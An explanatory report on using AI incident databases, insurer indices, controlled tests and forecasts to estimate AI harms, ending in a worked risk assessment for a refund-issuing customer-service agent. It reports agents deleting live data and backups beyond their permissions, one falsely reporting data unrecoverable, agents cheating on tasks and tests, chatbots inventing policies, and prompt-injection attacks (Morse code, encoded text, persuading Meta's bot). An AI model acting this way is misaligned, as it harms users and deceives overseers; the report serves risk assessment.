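Measuring incident stories as a share of all AI stories corrects for one source of error, the growth in AI coverage. If newspapers publish twice as many stories about AI, the number of incident stories will probably double too, and the share will stay the same. A stable share therefore suggests that much of the rise in AIM's count comes from growing coverage of AI in general.

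But the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much AI is used. Suppose that use of AI quadruples while AI news and incident stories both double. Incident stories are still the same share of AI news, but there are half as many per use. That could mean that AI became safer or that journalists lost interest in familiar failures. The share could also fall without any change in safety if journalists wrote many more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

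OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies a similar approach to particular subjects. It sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and identifies those whose share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining.

These shares add up to 100%, so a surge in one theme lowers the shares of the others. If privacy accounts for 20 of 100 entries one year and 30 of 300 the next, its share falls from 20% to 10% even though the number of privacy entries has grown by half. An assessor can use the themes to see which harms are attracting attention and may soon attract regulators, but a decline in a theme's share is not a reason to lower a risk's estimated likelihood.

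### The insurers' incident-to-usage index

Insurers need something closer to a harm rate to set prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with contributors from several insurers, looks for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. It compares the growth of two indices, each an average of several measures set to 1 in 2023.

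| | Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | AIID incidents involving generative AI; OpenAI's moderation figures; Anthropic's moderation figures; lawsuits | Gemini users; ChatGPT users; ChatGPT messages; text processed by models; companies' spending on models (counted twice) |
| Value in 2025 | 3.77 | 19.26 |

Incidents per unit of usage fell to 19.6% of the 2023 level (3.77/19.26). To see whether any single measure was responsible for the drop, Trout and colleagues removed each in turn, and the result ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%. When they removed two at a time, incidents per unit of usage still fell clearly in 44 of the 45 combinations, and the exception seems to come from missing data for 2023.

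This is good evidence that usage grew faster than recorded incidents. It is weaker evidence that AI became safer, because removing measures doesn't correct an error they share. Trout and colleagues suspect that AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy, which would make the index fall even if AI became no safer. The moderation figures have a different bias. They include banned accounts and removed content, so they rise when a company looks harder for abuse.

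The size of the fall also depends heavily on the measure of usage. Companies' spending on models grew 25-fold while AIID incidents roughly doubled, so incidents per unit of spending fell to 8.7% of their earlier level. The only comparison that takes both figures from one company shows a fall of only about 12%, because OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while its daily messages grew 5.8-fold. Models that reason at length also process far more text for each answer, which raises the usage index without creating more opportunities for harm.

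The index doesn't measure severity either. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If severity is rising, an insurer could face fewer claims per customer and still lose more money. An assessor also can't multiply a particular product's risk by 19.6%, because the index combines products ranging from chatbots to business software and has only three yearly values.

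### What an empty search means

Often the assessor has no trend to analyse because the search finds nothing. Suppose that systems like the new one have caused 10 harms, and that each had a 2% chance of entering the database after passing through the six filters described earlier. The expected number of records is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. Each harm has a 98% chance of being missed, so if the harms reach the database independently, the chance of finding none is

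0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

So an empty search is the most likely result even though 10 people came to harm. The inclusion probability makes an enormous difference:

| Inclusion probability | Expected records from 10 harms | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10% | 1 | 35% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |

Abraham and colleagues call a period without records "No Evidenced Occurrence", and warn that this "absence of evidence" does not show that no incidents occurred. For example, AIID had no self-driving incidents in 54% of the months they compared with California's register, but companies were reporting collisions to the state throughout.

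A search that finds no records can still set an upper limit on the number of harms. With an inclusion probability of 2%, the chance of finding no record of 150 harms is about 5% (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the assessor can be fairly confident that there were fewer than 150. When the inclusion probability is low, the limit is roughly 3 divided by that probability. If similar systems have held a million conversations, the harm rate is probably below 150 per million, though this is far from proof that the systems are safe.

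The assessor rarely knows the inclusion probability exactly. In the earlier example of a database that contained three out of ten known cases, the plausible range of 7% to 65% would put the limit anywhere from about 40 harms down to 3. The low end of that probability range is the safer choice. If hardly anyone has used a similar system, the limit on the harm rate will be so high that the search result will be almost uninformative.

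### Rates from controlled tests

Unlike incident databases, tests provide a known number of opportunities for failure. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

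The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 8.0% and 62.8%. Because each model faces the same scenarios, these scores are a much better basis for comparing models than incident counts, which mostly reflect how many people use each model.

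However, an average can hide where the failures are. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. If that scenario resembled the buyer's use, the relevant rate would be 20%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for a buyer to check whether a scenario resembles their use.

Test rates also differ from rates in use because tests deliberately include many situations where failure is likely. Suppose that the clinic's agent uses a model that cheats in 4.1% of such situations, but that only one booking in 200 presents one. The agent would then cheat in about one booking in 5,000. If a tenth of those cases harmed a patient, the harm rate would be about one in 50,000 bookings. The figures of one in 200 and one tenth are guesses, and the clinic would have to replace them with evidence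 from a trial. Test rates can also be too low, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The measured rate also depends on how hard testers look for failures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs of 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. Earlier reviews of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the reviews covered different models and one used a different denominator. But automated reviewers miss cases, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST describes its figures as what its tool detected rather than a definite measure of any model's behaviour.

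Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis added strict rules against cheating, the overall rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it rose for four models. A clinic therefore can't assume that a public score will hold for an agent with its own instructions, tools and permissions.

Testing the finished system avoids much of this uncertainty. If the clinic runs 300 realistic bookings and finds no wrongful cancellation, it can be about 95% confident that the rate in similar conditions is below 3/300, or 1%. With 1,000 bookings a week, that would still allow for up to 10 wrongful cancellations a week. To show that a harm occurs less than once in a million bookings, the clinic would need about three million test runs without a failure. For harms that rare, limiting what the agent can do makes more sense than trying to measure how often it goes wrong.

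## Forecasting future harms from past records

Three hundred test bookings can show how the clinic's agent behaves today, but next year it may run on a different model, with more permissions and more patients. An assessor therefore has to make a forecast. Past records can support several kinds of forecast, and each needs different evidence.

| What to forecast | Evidence needed | How to check the forecast |
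|---|---|---|
| Entries in a database | Past counts and stable editorial rules | Count the entries later |
| Harms in the world | Separate forecasts of exposure and the harm rate | Compare with crash registers, company logs or other sources outside the news |
| Failures of a particular system | Past cases that arose in similar conditions, plus tests of the system | Follow that system and similar ones after launch, including those that never fail |

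The number of entries is the easiest quantity to forecast, since the counts are public and anyone can check the result. It is also the least useful for assessing a particular system.

### A forecast of AIID's growth to 2030

Between November 2025 and January 2026, a team from a forecasting hackathon published a statistical model of AIID's yearly totals. Their main forecast was that AIID could record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030.

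The model starts with a Poisson regression, a standard method for counting events. Leaving out some smoothing, the expected total μ for a year is

log μ = a + b × year + c × max(0, year − 2021).

The total grows by a fixed percentage each year, with one change to that percentage in 2021, when the AI Incident Database's counts began to climb faster. The team gave recent years more weight and constrained the forecast so that it could not fall from one year to the next.

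In a Poisson model the variance equals the mean, so a year with 400 expected incidents would usually end with between about 360 and 440. Real totals vary more, because one new kind of scam can produce dozens of entries and editors add incidents in batches. The team's simulations therefore used a negative-binomial distribution, which has a variance of μ + αμ², where μ is the mean and α measures the extra variation.

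A second model divides each total among the seven MIT risk domains. It gives extra weight to domains that have recently surged, then blends the shares with historical averages and an equal split. The table shows the median forecasts for four of the domains.

| Domain | 2024 (recorded) | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 83 | 76 | 118 | 691 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 64 | 92 | 419 |
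| System safety and failures | 40 | 42 | 59 | 206 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4 | 20 | 27 | 82 |
| All seven domains | 215 | 302 | 438 | 1,902 |

The 90% interval for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents. The 6- to 11-fold rise comes from dividing those figures by 215, which the team gives as the total for 2025 in one place and for 2024 in another. Dividing by the team's own forecast of 302 for 2025 gives a 4- to 8-fold rise.

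#### The backtests

To test the model, the team fitted it using only the data from before each year from 2022 to 2024, then forecast that year. It compared each forecast with a naive baseline, which scaled up the average of the previous three years by the recent growth rate.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
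| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The baseline was closer in two of the three years, so the model's better average depends entirely on 2024. The team reasonably argues that accuracy matters most when counts surge, but one surge is weak evidence that the model will predict the next one.

All three totals fell within the model's 90% intervals, which the team calls well calibrated, but the team had adjusted the intervals' width until they covered those same three years. The intervals for 2030 also look too narrow, since a forecast five years ahead should be less certain than one for next year. In the one-year-ahead backtests, the average relative width was 1.68. If that means the width divided by the forecast, as it usually does, the figure for 2030 is only (2,500 − 1,250)/1,902, or 0.66.

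### How the forecast has done so far

Stanford's AI Index counted 362 AIID incidents in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is 20% above the forecast of 302. Part of the gap comes from incidents added to the database late. The AI Index has 233 incidents for 2024, 8% more than the 215 in the forecasters' data, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the counts for past years keep changing. Raising the forecast by 8% gives about 327, still below 362.

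The division among domains was less accurate. The model assigned a quarter of the incidents in 2025 to malicious actors, but their share is 57% in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Differences in labeling may explain some of this gap. Blending the shares with an equal split probably also lowered the largest domain's share and raised those of the smallest, which would explain the jump in socioeconomic and environmental harm from 4 incidents to 20.

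The forecast for 2026 was 438 incidents. Atherton reports that the AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1361 by the end of January, and its home page showed Incident 1828 by mid-November. That is up to 467 new incidents in nine and a half months, so the forecast may have been too low again.

However, the forecast is for incidents that happened in 2026, and many of the new entries describe earlier ones. Of the 122 incidents numbered 1471 to 1592 in Atherton's list, 72 have a date in 2026. If the same share applied to all 467, about 275 would be from 2026. Editors will keep adding 2026 cases well into 2027, so it's too early to tell whether the total will reach 438.

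### Why entries and harms can diverge

AIID's growth also depends on the people who maintain it. The forecasters note that one person compiled half of the reports. If that person took a year off, AIID would probably record fewer incidents even if the amount of harm in the world stayed the same.

Suppose that the forecast of a 6.3-fold rise between 2025 and 2030 (1,902/302) turns out to be exactly right, and that use of AI grows tenfold over the same period. Since the number of records is exposure times harm rate times inclusion probability, the forecast fits very different outcomes:

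| Inclusion probability | Total harms | Harms per use |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Rise 3.2-fold | Fall by 68% |
| Halves | Rise 12.6-fold | Rise by 26% |

Backtesting against AIID cannot distinguish these outcomes, because both produce the same number of entries. The forecasters acknowledge that they are predicting recorded incidents rather than all AI harms. Their figures could help AIID plan its staffing, but forecasting harm would require separate estimates of how exposure and the harm rate will change.

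Forecasts also depend on the choice of database. AIM recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security, more than AIID recorded in all of 2025.

### LITMUS and the missing negatives

Even a perfect forecast of AIID's size would not help the clinic work out what its agent might do wrong. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether existing evidence can predict kinds of failure. They took 200 AIID incidents and had a language model rewrite each as a description of a planned system, as if nothing had gone wrong yet. For example, the model described Microsoft's Tay, which posted racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, as a general-purpose chatbot meant to give helpful answers.

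LITMUS then assesses whether a given risk applies to the description. It combines the risk and the description into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in voice control for cars", and splits this into smaller claims about parts of the system. It searches the web for evidence on each smaller claim and estimates the probability that the evidence supports it. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, LITMUS classifies the risk as relevant.

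A fair test also needs cases where the correct answer is "no", and no incident database contains any. AIID records that Tay produced toxic content, but not which risks Tay never posed. Without such cases, a program that flagged every risk for every system would get a perfect score. Tirupathi and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT invent 120 examples of a system paired with an irrelevant risk, such as discrimination by a lane-changing system that relies only on distance and speed sensors.

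They compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, a language model working on its own, and worded each claim both positively and negatively.

| Wording | Method | Real risks found (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is a risk" | LITMUS | 196 | 33 |
| "is a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 199 | 32 |
| "is not a risk" | LITMUS | 177 | 11 |
| "is not a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 55 |

LITMUS was no better than the plain model with the positive wording, but it raised far fewer false alarms with the negative wording. Its sources were also better. Only 14 of 75 citations from the plain model had the right author, year, venue and link, while LITMUS links to pages it has retrieved.

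The results are weaker evidence of foresight than they look. LITMUS searched the live web, and Tirupathi and colleagues don't describe removing pages published after the incidents. An article about Tay could therefore have supported the claim that a chatbot like Tay might produce toxic content. The invented negatives are also absurd enough to rule out without help, whereas the clinic needs to know which of a dozen plausible risks deserve attention.

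Research on how well a technology can work is a poor guide to how it will fail in a particular business, as one of LITMUS's errors illustrates. Zillow, a US property company, closed its home-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate. Given an anonymous description of the prediction system, LITMUS found research on highly accurate house-price models and counted it as evidence against the risk.

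LITMUS also treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that it will therefore tend to reject new hazards, and recommend using it alongside experts who can anticipate them.

A better test of LITMUS or RiskLens would be to freeze the databases on a certain date, predict failures for every system launched in the following year, and track them all, including the ones that caused no trouble.

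### Coding agents that deleted data

One series of incidents allows a rough check of what past records could have predicted. In the first, a Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent also wrongly reported that the database could not be restored.

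| Date | Agent | What it deleted or disrupted | What made this possible | In AIID by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | Replit | A company's live database | Write access to live data | July 2025 |
| 21 July 2025 | Google's Gemini CLI | A product manager's files | No check that a folder existed before files were moved there | October 2025 |
| 27 November 2025 | Google's Antigravity | A photographer's entire D drive | A mode that runs commands without approval | 28 March 2026 |
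| Mid-December 2025 | Amazon's Kiro | A cloud service, for 13 hours | Broader permissions than expected | 5 April 2026 |
| 26 February 2026 | Claude Code | A course platform and its automatic backups | An outdated configuration file and permission to run a "destroy" command | March 2026 |
| 24 April 2026 | Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 | The database and backups of PocketOS, which serves car-rental firms | An access token with broad powers | April 2026 |

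#### What an assessor could have known

Someone assessing PocketOS's use of coding agents in mid-April 2026 could have found all five earlier cases in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The Replit case showed that instructions might not stop an agent from changing live data. AIID's *Incident 1424*, on the course platform, showed that backups could disappear along with the database. The platform's owner, writing as alexeyondata, reports in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that recovery required Amazon's help and took about 24 hours.

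These cases suggest using separate credentials for test and live systems, requiring human approval for deletions, and keeping backups that the agent's account can't delete. These controls match what went wrong at PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment used a token to delete a live storage volume and its backups (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1469*). The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

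An assessor who relied on AIID alone at the start of 2026 would have found only the Replit and Gemini cases. Editors created AIID's Antigravity record four months after the event, according to its Japanese version, *インシデント 1433* (2026). The OECD's AIM entry, *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), is dated only three days after the event. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) also mentions the Replit case and advises readers to keep such tools well away from live systems.

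The immediate causes varied a lot. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, carried on as if it existed, and overwrote files. Antigravity issued a command for the whole drive instead of one folder. An assessor who concluded from the Replit case only that agents may ignore a freeze would have anticipated neither failure. The broader lesson, that an agent able to delete important data without approval may eventually do so, applies to all six cases.

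Amazon disputes that AI caused the Kiro outage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records that the company blames misconfigured access controls. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's argument that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". If Amazon is right, the failure was even easier to foresee, because excessive permissions were a known danger before AI agents existed.

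#### Allowing for hindsight

This series is easy to see now because a reader can pick out the matching cases in hindsight. AIID gained about 100 other incidents between August and October 2025, and an assessor reading them at the time could not have known which kinds would recur. The database also doesn't record the agents that had similar access and deleted nothing. The earlier cases therefore justified adding data deletion to the list of scenarios, but gave no basis for estimating its probability.

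Finding the cases was also harder than it looks from the table. AIID's automatic list of incidents similar to the PocketOS deletion contains an unbalanced video game, a security robot that fell into a fountain and a 2016 cryptocurrency hack, but none of the earlier deletions. To find those, an assessor would have had to search by what the agents could do rather than by similar wording.

The deletions continued after April. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after confusing a live environment with a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. A user reports in *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Antigravity wiped a laptop's C drive in July 2026. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled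 Windows junctions* attributes the loss to links between folders. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, though Cyera sells products to prevent such damage.

### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

Prediction is further advanced for conventional software flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attackers using a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, runs it and updates the scores daily. The model is trained on records of real attacks and uses information such as the type of flaw, the vendor and whether working attack code is public.

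FIRST tested the third version of EPSS on about 139,000 flaws that were public on 1 October 2023. Attackers were seen using 3,852 of them over the next 30 days. The table compares two rules a company might have used to decide which flaws to fix.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of fixed flaws that attackers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS severity of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
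| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3% | 63% | 65% |

EPSS saves a lot of work, but a company that followed only this rule would have left more than a third of the attacked flaws unpatched.

EPSS has advantages that AI incident forecasters lack. Every flaw has an identifying number, the outcome is known within a month, and the data include flaws that nobody attacks, which provide the negative cases that Tirupathi and colleagues had to invent.

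The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. To qualify, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. The catalogue isn't a forecast, so testing it means asking how much it misses. Mell and Spring propose estimating this from past EPSS scores. In simplified form, if p₁, p₂ and so on are a flaw's scores in successive 30-day periods, the probability that attackers have used it at least once is

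1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A flaw with an EPSS score of 2% in each of 12 periods would have a probability of 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, of having been attacked. Adding these probabilities for all flaws gives an expected number of attacked flaws, which can be compared with the number listed in the catalogue. Mell and Spring caution that some EPSS scores are inaccurate and that their method still needs testing against industry data.

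EPSS and CISA's catalogue cover only flaws with CVE numbers. CISA requires a number to list a flaw, and EPSS needs one to match the flaw with attacks that security sensors detect. Most jailbreaks have no number, and a network sensor would not distinguish a message that tricks the clinic's agent into revealing a diagnosis from ordinary conversation. The clinic can use both tools to decide which software packages to update first, but not to predict how its agent will behave. Even for packages, a low EPSS score means only that attacks on the flaw, anywhere, are unlikely in the next month. CVE records more than doubled in 2026, so the accuracy measured in 2023 may no longer hold.

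### Fast change and harms without precedent

The main objection to all these methods is that AI changes too quickly for old records to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. At that rate, agents in December 2026 can handle tasks about 19 times as long as agents could when the Replit agent deleted its database. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers' models of past losses will always lag behind, and that a large stock of old data will soon stop giving an insurer an advantage.

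New AI abilities also create harms that no earlier record could contain. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could affect thousands of businesses at once. A database of separate accidents is of little use for estimating the cost of such a failure.

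The records are even weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. If ten years passed without one, the average rate could still be as high as about 0.3 a year, at 95% confidence and assuming the risk stayed constant. For extreme cases such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, Trout and colleagues recommend modelling scenarios and arranging government support rather than waiting for loss data.

The same mechanisms of failure can recur even when the technology changes. The data deletions involved products from several companies and at least two generations of Claude, and the newer model still treated a live system as a test system. Shifat and colleagues also found old kinds of coding errors in the software around language models. Their evidence depends less on hindsight because they examined every advisory their search found instead of picking out a series.

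The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits both arguments. A risk register written a year earlier probably would not have listed it, but isolating a dangerous test is not a new idea.

Evidence of rapid change is a good reason to distrust old harm rates and worst-case estimates, but it doesn't show that familiar failures will disappear. Evidence that the same mechanisms recur justifies using old cases to list scenarios and choose controls, but it can't show how often those scenarios will occur or that the list is complete. Assessors should therefore estimate each scenario's likelihood from tests of the current model, and repeat those tests whenever the model or its permissions change.

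Neither argument gives a probability for a catastrophe that has never happened. As with other very rare harms, the clinic's best protection is to restrict what the agent can access.

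## A worked assessment of a customer-service agent

A retailer wants an AI agent to answer questions about its policies, read customers' emails and issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. It expects 20,000 conversations a month. The retailer and all its figures, including its pilot results, are invented, but the incidents and vulnerability records are real.

If about 2,000 of the monthly conversations involve a refund and the average refund is $45 (both figures are invented), the agent will normally pay out about $90,000 a month. If people found a way to get the full $200 in every conversation, it would pay out $4 million a month.

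### Searching for incidents

Because this agent can pay out money, the assessor should search for agents in any industry that could do so, as well as for customer-service chatbots.

| Source | Search terms or filters | Records that match |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | "support bot"; "chatbot inaccurate" | Cursor; Meta; Air Canada |
| AIID | "bot transfer" | A trading bot linked to Grok |
| AIM | Business function "citizen/customer service"; task "interaction support/chatbots" | Air Canada |
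| AIM | "chatbot price" | BMW Toronto |
| Trade press | "AI agent" with "wrong price" | Who Gives A Crap |
| AVID and GitHub | Names of the agent's software packages; "jailbreak"; "prompt injection" | LangChain; LlamaIndex; Langflow; Amazon Rufus |

AIID's automatic list of similar incidents is as unhelpful for the Air Canada case as it was for PocketOS.

#### Four agents that gave wrong answers

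In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It suggested that he buy a regular ticket and claim a partial refund within 90 days, according to *AI Gone Wild*, an account of the case by the law firm Manatt. The airline then refused the refund. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees, and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity (AI Incident Database, *Incident 639*).

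AIM also lists this case, as OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024). The entry uses the date of the ruling, which came 15 months after the conversation, so a program that looked for duplicates only among records dated within 45 days of each other would count the case twice.

In April 2025, customers of the coding assistant Cursor found that switching devices logged them out. Fortune reports that an email from "Sam" called this expected behaviour under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says that some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

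The toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap had a similar problem in 2026, with a different cause. It was raising the price of 48 rolls from $66.00 to $69.50, but its email to customers mistakenly said 24 rolls. When a customer queried this, the AI agent confirmed the wrong number and apologised for the unclear message, according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*. The company shut the agent down. CX Foundation (2026) reports that the company was still deciding what role AI should play in customer support.

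Cursor's agent invented a policy, while Who Gives A Crap's agent repeated an error the company had made. A retailer that checked its agent's answers only against its own documents might therefore catch an invented policy but miss an error in the documents. Some test questions should cover points on which two of the retailer's documents disagree.

In June 2026 a BMW dealership's chatbot in Toronto offered to buy back a customer's car for the amount he still owed on his loan. The dealership withdrew the offer, then honoured it after press coverage (OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026)). The case exposes a gap in the retailer's plan, because the $200 limit covers what the agent can pay but not what it can promise. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary, argues that a business should stand behind what its chatbot says. It cites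 an anonymous Reddit post about a chat assistant that offered 80% off to a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The post is weak evidence that this happened, but it is reason enough to test whether the retailer's agent will invent a discount.

Neither the BMW case nor the toilet-paper case was among the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026. An assessor who searched only AIID that summer would have missed both.

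#### Two agents that outsiders exploited

In spring 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support tool to take over Instagram accounts. The campaign lasted nearly seven weeks and compromised at least 20,225 accounts, according to The Decoder. AIID and AIM both list the case, with dates only a day apart, so this duplicate is easy to merge.

Accounts of the cause differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510* says that hackers allegedly convinced the chatbot to change the email addresses on accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a vulnerability in an "AI-assisted account recovery system". According to CyberInsider, Meta said that the tool worked as intended and that the bug was in separate code.

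The retailer can prepare for both possibilities. If the refund software itself checks that an order belongs to the logged-in customer, a customer can't get a refund on someone else's order by persuading the agent. Testing that check without going through the agent could reveal a bug like the one Meta describes.

The sixth case, Incident 1556 in Atherton's list, involves a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok. In May 2026 a user of X reportedly sent a message in Morse code that led the bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The case is relevant because the retailer's customer-service agent can also move money in response to a stranger's message.

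Three months earlier, AVID had listed a prompt injection that used Morse code against several OpenAI models (AVID-2026-R0120). Someone assessing the trading bot in April could have found that record and tried the same attack on the bot, although the record concerned a different company's models.

### Searching for vulnerabilities

Suppose the retailer's developers used three open-source packages: LangChain to connect the model to its tools, LlamaIndex to search the policy documents, and Langflow to build an early prototype. AVID has a relevant record for each package and one for a comparable product.

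| Record | Product | Flaw | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID-2026-R0016 (CVE-2024-10940) | LangChain | Templates for image prompts can expose sensitive system information | Check the version, especially if customers can send photos of damaged goods |
| AVID-2026-R0027 (CVE-2024-12909) | LlamaIndex | Hostile text can become a database command and then run code | Check the version; give the agent a database account that can only read |
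| AVID-2026-R0058 (CVE-2025-3248) | Langflow before 1.3.0 | An outsider can run code without logging in | Update it, and make sure the old prototype isn't still online |
| AVID-2026-R0124 | Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant | Text encoded as numbers gets past its restrictions | Send the agent encoded requests |

Only the Langflow title gives the affected versions, so the assessor has to open GitHub's advisories for the other packages. A list of the agent's Python and JavaScript packages is a good start, because 258 of the 295 advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected came from the main package registries for those two languages.

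### Records to reject

The log should include the records the assessor rejected and why, so that a reviewer can disagree.

- AI Incident Database's *Incident 999* matches "support chatbot", but the chatbot was part of a criminals' website that imitated Meta's support. It may have been a person typing. The retailer could suffer from a fake site like this, but its own agent would not be the cause.
- OECD's *AI Chatbots Posing as Humans Frustrate Consumers* (2024) is a composite narrative about companies that make it hard to reach a person. The assessor should not count it as an event, but can borrow the complaint as a test and see how long it takes a frustrated customer to reach the retailer's staff.
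- Incident 1401, in which a US state's AI phone system reportedly failed callers who asked for Spanish, doesn't apply yet, because the retailer will start in English. It will apply if the retailer adds a language.
- AVID's records on memory errors in PyTorch don't apply because the retailer pays for a hosted model and doesn't run one itself. Jailbreaks of image generators don't apply because the agent makes no images.
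- AVID-2026-R0026 describes a flaw in RAGFlow, another document-search program, which the retailer hasn't installed.

CallSphere's *AI Agent Failures*, a vendor's blog post, describes an Air Canada agent that put 1,247 passengers on the wrong flights in January 2026. If true, this would be the most serious customer-service failure in the file, but none of the 257 incidents that AIID added between February and July 2026 resembles it. Absence from the database is usually weak evidence that an incident didn't happen, but an airline's mistake on that scale should have attracted plenty of coverage. The assessor should leave the story out unless an independent source confirms it.

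Two weak records are worth keeping as leads. In *Incident 748* of the AI Incident Database, a PayPal customer reported that the company's assistant had announced a declined transaction that never took place. CX Foundation describes a Facebook support agent that gave a customer an invented ticket number in April 2026. Both suggest the retailer's agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't.

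### A risk that no record suggested

None of these records involves a correct refund issued at the wrong time. The assessor can find such a risk with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, her approach treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen because a safety rule is missing or unenforced, or because feedback is missing, wrong or late.

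To use STPA, the assessor lists each action the agent can take and asks when it would be unsafe. For a refund, the main questions are:

1. What if the agent doesn't issue a refund that the customer is due?
2. What if it issues one that the customer isn't due?
3. What if it issues a correct refund too early, too late or in the wrong order?

The third question leads to a problem with the customer's bank. Suppose a customer returns a $120 coat, gets impatient and asks her bank to reverse the payment. She then emails the retailer. The agent sees a paid order and a returned coat, so it refunds $120, and a week later the bank takes back another $120. The agent and the bank both followed policy, but the retailer paid twice because the agent couldn't see the dispute.

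This could happen often without reaching an incident database, because the customer has no reason to complain and a journalist has no reason to write about it. The retailer's payment records are a much better source. In this example, they show that about 10 customers a month (range 5 to 20) ask for a refund while a bank dispute is open.

### Controls that other companies used

Popchanovska and colleagues' classification of incident responses is a useful source of ideas for controls. It builds on an MIT classification that sorts 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks into four categories: governance, technical security, operations and transparency. A company can plan most of these measures in advance. Popchanovska and colleagues compared them with what companies, courts and others reportedly did after real incidents, and added four categories: restrictions on the system, legal action, financial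 remedies and denial. The expanded classification has 32 subcategories.

Some of the responses below come from Meta's statements about the Instagram case, quoted in GB News' *'Massive exploit' of Meta AI chatbot*.

| Category | What happened after a past failure | What the retailer can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | Who Gives A Crap and Meta switched their tools off | A switch that stops refunds but leaves policy answers running |
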